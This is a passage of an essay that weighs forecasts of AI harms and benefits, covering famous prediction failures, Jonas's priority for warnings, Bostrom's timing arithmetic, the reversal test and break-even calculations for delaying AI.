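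AI has since become much better at such attacks. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The median cost for the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was $168. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

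This result supports the warnings about what AI would be able to do, but it isn't itself a harm. The same is true of the evidence on biological weapons. Respondents to the 2025 survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats to "high" that year, and OpenAI did. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help people with only basic training to create such threats. The rating describes what somebody could do with the model and doesn't show that anyone has done it.

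Software can do most of the work in attacking computers, as it can in proving theorems, so harm from cyberattacks may arrive before benefits that have to wait for clinical trials. But defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses.

The best-known warning about jobs has not yet been proved right or wrong. In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. US unemployment was then about 4%. Karger and colleagues describe the evidence so far as mixed. One study found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar fall among young workers, but the fall was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI.

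### Famous misses on every side

Optimists, pessimists and sceptics have all made confident predictions about AI that failed:

| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer, 1965 | Machines would do any work a man can do within 20 years | They could not in 1985 |
| Elon Musk, 2014 | AI risked causing something seriously dangerous within five years, ten at most | No AI disaster by 2024 |
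| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016 | AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Hospitals still employ radiologists, and the US has more of them |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020 | None by then |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher, January 2022 | A system trained only on text would never learn that an object moves with the table it is on | Chatbots could explain it by 2023 |
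| President of the Clay Mathematics Institute, June 2025 | AI was very far from contributing anything serious on the Millennium problems | AI solved one 15 months later |

Musk expected both a disaster and a great convenience too soon. Perhaps he overestimated how fast AI would change the world in general, and not the good or the bad in particular. Hinton now warns that AI could wipe out humanity, so he too has been among the optimists about its usefulness and the pessimists about its dangers. (The robotaxis did begin to arrive. By the end of 2024, driverless cars provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips, according to the background estimate that LEAP gave its forecasters.)

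The two sceptics made a different kind of mistake. Each claimed that AI was not close to doing something that it soon did. The table contains only famous failures, so it can't show how often each group is wrong.

We can only score past warnings on the dangers that somebody thought of, and some harms were not prominent in the famous warnings. In 2024, for example, a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself.

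### Does accuracy now show who is right about extinction?

To see whether the best short-term forecasters agreed about long-term risks, the organisers of the 2022 tournament divided participants into four groups by short-term accuracy. They found almost no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about the risk of extinction. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

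This is a weak test because only 38 questions had answers and most participants had similar accuracy scores, which could make even a real link hard to detect. More questions will have answers in 2030.

In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 also scored about as well as those who expected them later. Some worried forecasters did very well. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two of its staff came 10th and 16th out of 413 people. But someone who accurately predicts next year's test scores may still be wrong about whether anyone will be able to control the machines that follow.

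In late 2021 and early 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers who worry about AI, made a small bet on whether AI would win gold at the math Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at about 8%. AI did reach the gold-medal standard. Because Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely, someone who had trusted the two equally should now be about 67% confident that he had the better understanding of AI progress in mathematics. The result is no reason to share his near-certainty that superhuman AI would kill everyone, because the Olympiad did not test that claim.

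Faster progress makes transformative AI more likely to arrive soon, and with it both catastrophe and utopia. But the sceptics in the eight-week debate of 2023 were already 90% sure that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, so becoming certain of it would barely change their forecast of catastrophe.

Many of them expected the world to keep changing slowly, so the speed of progress could matter more to them. Rapid success in mathematics is some evidence against that expectation. Faster change would leave society less time to adapt, but it could also bring cures sooner. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts had raised their estimates of how much AI would change society by 2040, and those higher estimates are compatible with either outcome.

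The AI Futures Project now expects very fast progress. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029, and the other members expected it later than he did. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

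The group's main reason for changing its forecast is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The group published its update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. The update is itself a forecast, so it can't count as evidence that earlier forecasts of rapid progress were right. But it includes a date, so we will know by the end of 2027 whether the predicted AI exists.

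## When harsher or gentler scrutiny of warnings is justified

Governments have to decide what to do about advanced AI before anyone can check most of the forecasts about it. If a mistake in one direction would do far more damage than a mistake in the other, governments may have good reason to treat warnings and promises differently on purpose. But they can have a reason to act on a warning sooner without having any more reason to believe it.

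### Jonas and the prophecy of doom

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a well-known case for favouring warnings in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, a book on the ethics of technology published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. In the English preface, he proposes a "pragmatic rule to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" (quoted in Dinneen, 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*).

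Jonas's reasons for the rule are that the stakes are enormous and that people can't foresee most of what their technology will do. He bases it on a principle he treats as an axiom, that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity or with what makes people human.

Jonas's rule concerns how much attention people give warnings and whether they act on them. *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1* (Gabriel, 2018) excerpts the German text, in which Jonas asks people to give the prophecy of doom "mehr Gehör", or more of a hearing. A person can listen to a warning, and even act on it, while thinking it will probably prove false. Neither wording implies that prophecies of doom come true more often than prophecies of bliss. Jonas also wrote that a prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books), and that it would be unjust to mock the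 alarmists afterwards if things turned out well.

Jonas's rule is stricter than the precautionary principle, which many governments accept in environmental law. Under that principle, governments may take precautions before the science is certain, and they adjust them as knowledge improves. According to *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019), Jonas considered the mere possibility of the worst case enough reason for precaution, regardless of its probability.

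The problem is that a worst case is possible whatever people do. An advanced AI might kill everyone, but without one, people might fail to stop an engineered virus that does the same. If possibility were enough, the rule would forbid both building the AI and not building it. To choose between them, a government has to judge which disaster is more likely.

Jonas does sometimes allow a person to risk other people's interests to avert the greatest evil, but never to bring about the greatest good. He thought this ruled out great technological ventures, since they aim to improve a life that is already bearable. By his reasoning, an AI company couldn't justify a risk of extinction by promising to make everyone rich.

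People who favour building advanced AI might still invoke Jonas's exception, which permits risking the species to avert the greatest evil. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal condition, in this case the ageing and disease that will otherwise kill everyone now alive. A follower of Jonas could answer that humanity has always survived the deaths of its members, so ordinary death isn't the greatest evil and can't justify risking the species. Forecasts can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether to put individual people or humanity as a whole first.

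### What people can't undo

If a government wrongly delays an AI that would have cured dementia, later patients can still have the cure, but nobody can correct the mistake of permitting an AI that kills everyone. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1980), Jonas calls the combination of irreversible effects and enormous scale a new factor in ethics. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. According to the Australian Treasury (2026) website, roughly 100 billion people have lived so far and trillions more might follow.

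But delaying the benefits is acceptable only from the point of view of humanity as a whole. About 170,000 people die every day, and a cure that arrives next year will be too late for those who die before then.

Waiting also has to teach people something. Suppose that building a certain AI has a 90% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 500 units of harm. Waiting ten years would reduce the good from 100 to 95. The average results are:

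Build now: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40
Wait, find out whether it is safe, and build it only if it is: 0.9 × 95 = 85.5
Wait, learn nothing and build it anyway: 0.9 × 95 − 0.1 × 500 = 35.5

The expected benefit more than doubles if researchers use the waiting time to find out whether the AI is safe. If they learn nothing, waiting only reduces and delays the benefit.

Some lost benefits would be permanent too. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it can achieve. A worldwide ban on AI that no later generation could lift might do the second. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to avoid permanent bans as well as dangerous launches, and to prefer precautions that end on a fixed date unless governments renew them.

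### Acting sooner without believing more

As in the smoke alarm example, a person can sensibly act on a 1% chance of disaster while still believing the chance is 1%. Some thinkers want people to believe disaster is more likely so that they will act. According to Rosenberger, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy holds that people must believe an environmental catastrophe is certain, because otherwise they won't find the determination to prevent it. Jonas considered whether leaders might have to deceive the public to stop an ecological disaster, though Dinneen reads those passages as warnings meant to frighten readers into changing while they still have a choice.

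Inflating a probability can make people less safe, because they use probabilities to compare dangers. Suppose a government can afford to halve either a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe or a 2% chance of an equally deadly pandemic, but not both. Halving the pandemic risk would remove one percentage point, and halving the AI risk only half a point. If an adviser who wants people to take AI seriously reports 5% instead of 1%, halving the AI risk will seem to remove 2.5 points, so the government will choose that and leave the larger danger untouched.

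Officials may also count the same caution twice. A minister might think that ignoring a true warning would be 19 times as bad as heeding a false one, and so act on any danger with at least a 5% chance. Her adviser believes a particular disaster has a 1% chance but reports 10% because it would be so terrible, so she acts. If he always multiplies by ten, she will act on anything he believes has at least a 0.5% chance. That would make sense only if ignoring a true warning were 199 times as bad as heeding a false one, which neither of them thinks.

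An alarming forecast can have a large influence without any exaggeration. Someone who equally trusts two forecasters, one who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance and one who gives it 0.1%, might average the two and get about 5%, which is half the higher figure but 50 times the lower one. Forecasts of 10% and 0.1% that AI will end most disease would also average about 5%, so this effect is no reason to favour warnings over promises.

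### Precautions that kill

Sunstein argues in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that a strict precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions create risks of their own. When a regulator demands more tests of a new drug, some patients are protected from side effects, but others die waiting for it. Sunstein still accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also weigh the precautions' downsides.

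Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power shows how much harm acting on a warning can do. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government decided to close all the country's reactors. An ethics committee had advised that it could be rational to base policy on how bad an accident might be, even if one was unlikely. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, because coal and gas plants replaced much of the lost electricity.

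Bostrom's 2026 paper makes the most radical argument of this kind about AI. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that building it immediately kills everyone, building it raises average life expectancy when:

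(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on how much the promised medicine would extend life. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

An average can also make a terrible gamble look attractive. At a 96% risk of death, the average remaining life would be 0.04 × 1,400 = 56 years, which is more than 40, but almost certainly everyone would die at once. Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time and that people care less about the distant future. The best delay is then usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an earlier launch, because researchers either finish quickly or gain little by waiting.

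The calculation counts only people alive today. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom told a critic that this was one element of a more complex moral view, not an overall verdict. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still finds the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. His generation has more to gain from quick cures than most, but at 58 he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

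### The reversal test

Some people may resist new technology out of status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for an option because it is already in place. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which had much more reliable service than the other. About 60% of each group chose the combination of price and reliability they already had, and under 6% chose the other group's level of reliability.

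Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. Someone who thinks that both increasing and decreasing a quantity would be bad must explain why the present level happens to be better than those just above and below it. Without a good explanation, we have reason to suspect the bias. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to human intelligence, which many people would not want science to raise and would certainly not want it to lower.

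The same question applies to the speed of AI development. In the 2023 survey, about a quarter of AI researchers preferred the current pace to a slower or faster one. Today's pace depends on chip supplies, investors' moods and competition between companies, so it would be a coincidence if it were also best for humanity. People who want a different pace don't have to explain that coincidence, but they still need evidence for their view.

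A defender of the current pace could argue that any change would be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord designed a second version of the test for this reply, which can also be adapted to AI. Suppose an earthquake destroys several chip factories, and governments keep AI development on pace by paying for more efficient software. When the factories reopen, AI will advance faster than it did before the earthquake. The defender then has to either accept the faster pace or explain why the old one was better.

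Under the reversal test, risk can be a good reason to prefer the status quo. Bostrom and Ord accept that it may be prudent to leave things alone when a change offers little benefit and could do enormous harm. They add that unexpected results can also be good. For example, a tribe of early human ancestors deciding whether to become more intelligent could not have foreseen music or literature. Uncertainty therefore favours the status quo only if the expected harm of a change exceeds its expected benefit.

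The reversal test is less useful for very large changes. A small change in one direction or the other should usually improve things, but a large one can easily overshoot. Transformative AI would be a very large change, so people can support slightly better AI and oppose superintelligence without bias. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they missed one way of answering it.

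### What a year's delay would have to achieve

A rough calculation can show how much safer a delay would have to make AI to justify the lives lost by waiting. LEAP's experts expect that by 2050, rapid AI progress would save a little over 1.1 million more lives a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria than slow progress would. If a delay pushed this whole improvement back by a year, about 1.1 million more people would die, equal to one year of lives saved at the 2050 rate.

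Suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of the world's 8 billion people, or 800 million. The delay breaks even when it reduces the probability of catastrophe by:

1.1 million / 800 million ≈ 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points

Cutting the risk from 5% to 4.86% would be enough. But the answer changes greatly with the assumptions. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, which gives an upper limit on the lives that AI could save:

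| Lives that a year's delay costs | Break-even if catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | Break-even if it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 0.14 points | 0.014 points |
| 62 million | 7.8 points | 0.78 points |

Someone who expects AI to end almost all death therefore needs much stronger evidence that a delay would make people safer. The difference between the top and bottom rows comes entirely from how strongly a person believes the hopeful forecast, so anyone using this calculation has to examine the promises as carefully as the warnings.

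The calculation leaves out future generations. Including them favours delay, because their loss would make extinction far worse than 8 billion deaths. The calculation also treats all deaths alike, although malaria mostly kills young children, who lose more years of life than an average victim of a catastrophe would. Counting years instead of deaths would make delay look worse, as would including the income and comfort that delay would postpone.

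Delay could also create dangers. Cautious companies might stop while reckless ones continued, or unused chips might pile up and make later progress more sudden. Meanwhile, people would remain exposed to pandemics and wars that AI might have helped prevent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs these other dangers against the danger of launching and concludes that it is rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more.

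Perhaps the most important omission is whether a delay would reduce the risk at all. If nobody did any useful safety work during the year, the lives would be lost without any reduction in risk. A proposal for delay therefore needs a plan for using the time. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power among more companies and countries. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, the delay would last 12 years. At 1.1 million lives a year, it would have to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by about 1.65 percentage points to break even. A reduction of that size is small if the risk starts at 25%, but impossible if it starts at 1%.

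### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

When the stakes are large enough, multiplying them by a probability can make even a ridiculous claim seem important. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people unless he gets five dollars. Yudkowsky called the problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite happiness makes it worth believing in God. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, the mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he promises an enormous reward instead.

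Suppose that the owner of the wallet would lose one day of happiness by handing it over, and that he thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger will keep his word. Handing it over then has the higher expected value if the mugger promises more than a trillion happy days. If the owner lowers the probability, the mugger can promise more.

*Astronomical Waste* shows how similar arithmetic can favour both speed and safety. Bostrom estimates that our cluster of galaxies could support about 10^23 human beings, so each second of delay in settling it loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives, which seems to favour speed. Safety matters more, however, because galaxies last for billions of years. Ten million years is only 1% of a billion years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of that length.

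That conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist. Someone who cares only about those already alive, or sure to be born, has to balance the danger of AI against the danger of dying before its benefits arrive. Bostrom argues that even for them, a 1% chance of living for billions of years could be worth an enormous amount. So people can use vast stakes to defend rushing AI development as well as delaying it.

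Suppose someone says that AI deserves a ban because there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the ban would save humanity's future. With 10^23 possible people, that chance is worth 100 billion lives on average:

10^23 × 10^−12 = 10^11

An opponent can reply that the ban also has a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the same future, by leaving people defenceless against some later danger. The two chances cancel out, so the supporter of the ban needs another premise, such as evidence that the first chance is larger, or Jonas's axiom that nobody may gamble with humanity. Someone who says that even a tiny chance of near-immortality justifies rushing also needs another premise, perhaps that people alive today matter more than those who might exist later.

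A person could avoid both kinds of Pascal's mugging by ignoring any probability below some cutoff, such as one in a billion. But this would not dismiss the main forecasts about AI, because the median AI researcher gave each extreme at least a 5% chance. People can take chances of that size seriously without relying on enormous stakes to make up for a tiny probability.

### Familiar and unprecedented risks

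Warnings could also deserve extra attention if people tend to overlook them. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) suggests that the public worries more than experts about striking risks that people have already experienced, but less about rare catastrophes. Wiener attributes this neglect to both psychology and politics. People have no memory of such a disaster, and they don't feel a thousand times worse about a thousand times as many deaths. The threat of punishment is also weak, because a big enough disaster would destroy the courts and voters who might punish those responsible.

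The evidence on AI is mixed. LEAP's public group thought a serious AI disaster less likely than experts did, as Wiener would expect. But most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about AI threatening human survival, which does not look like neglect. They may say they are worried without doing much about it.

People have no memory of a world without most diseases, so they may overlook unprecedented benefits just as they may overlook unprecedented catastrophes. Wiener warns that poorly chosen precautions against one catastrophe could bring about another. If people neglect rare catastrophes, governments should pay someone to study them, but that neglect is no reason for a researcher who has spent ten years thinking about extinction to raise their own estimate.

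### When unequal treatment is defensible

A government can reasonably act on a warning at a lower probability than it would require for a promise if the harm would be permanent, the precaution is a small burden and easy to lift, and people will learn something while it is in place. Requiring a company to let outsiders test a powerful model for three months before release meets these conditions fairly well.

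A warning needs stronger evidence when its proposed remedy is costly, coercive or hard to reverse. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would be all three, so its supporters need stronger evidence than people who want three months of testing. This is the sound part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the burden of evidence.

Promises about AI deserve gentle scrutiny when testing them takes few resources and failure does little damage. A laboratory can test an AI-designed drug on cells without first proving that AI will end disease. Scrutiny should be harsh when the people making the promises want to take an irreversible step that would endanger others. If a company wants to launch an AI that its own staff think has a 10% chance of killing everyone, it should have to show much more than that the promised cures are plausible.

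None of these conditions justifies changing a probability. That requires different evidence, or a record showing that forecasts of one kind tend to be too high or too low. A minister who adopts an unequal standard can check it by writing it down without the words "doom" and "bliss" and seeing whether it still makes sense. "Be slow to do what nobody can undo" passes, and it restrains both a reckless launch and a permanent ban. "Believe the people who are frightened" and "believe the people who are building it" fail because each simply favors one side's forecasts.
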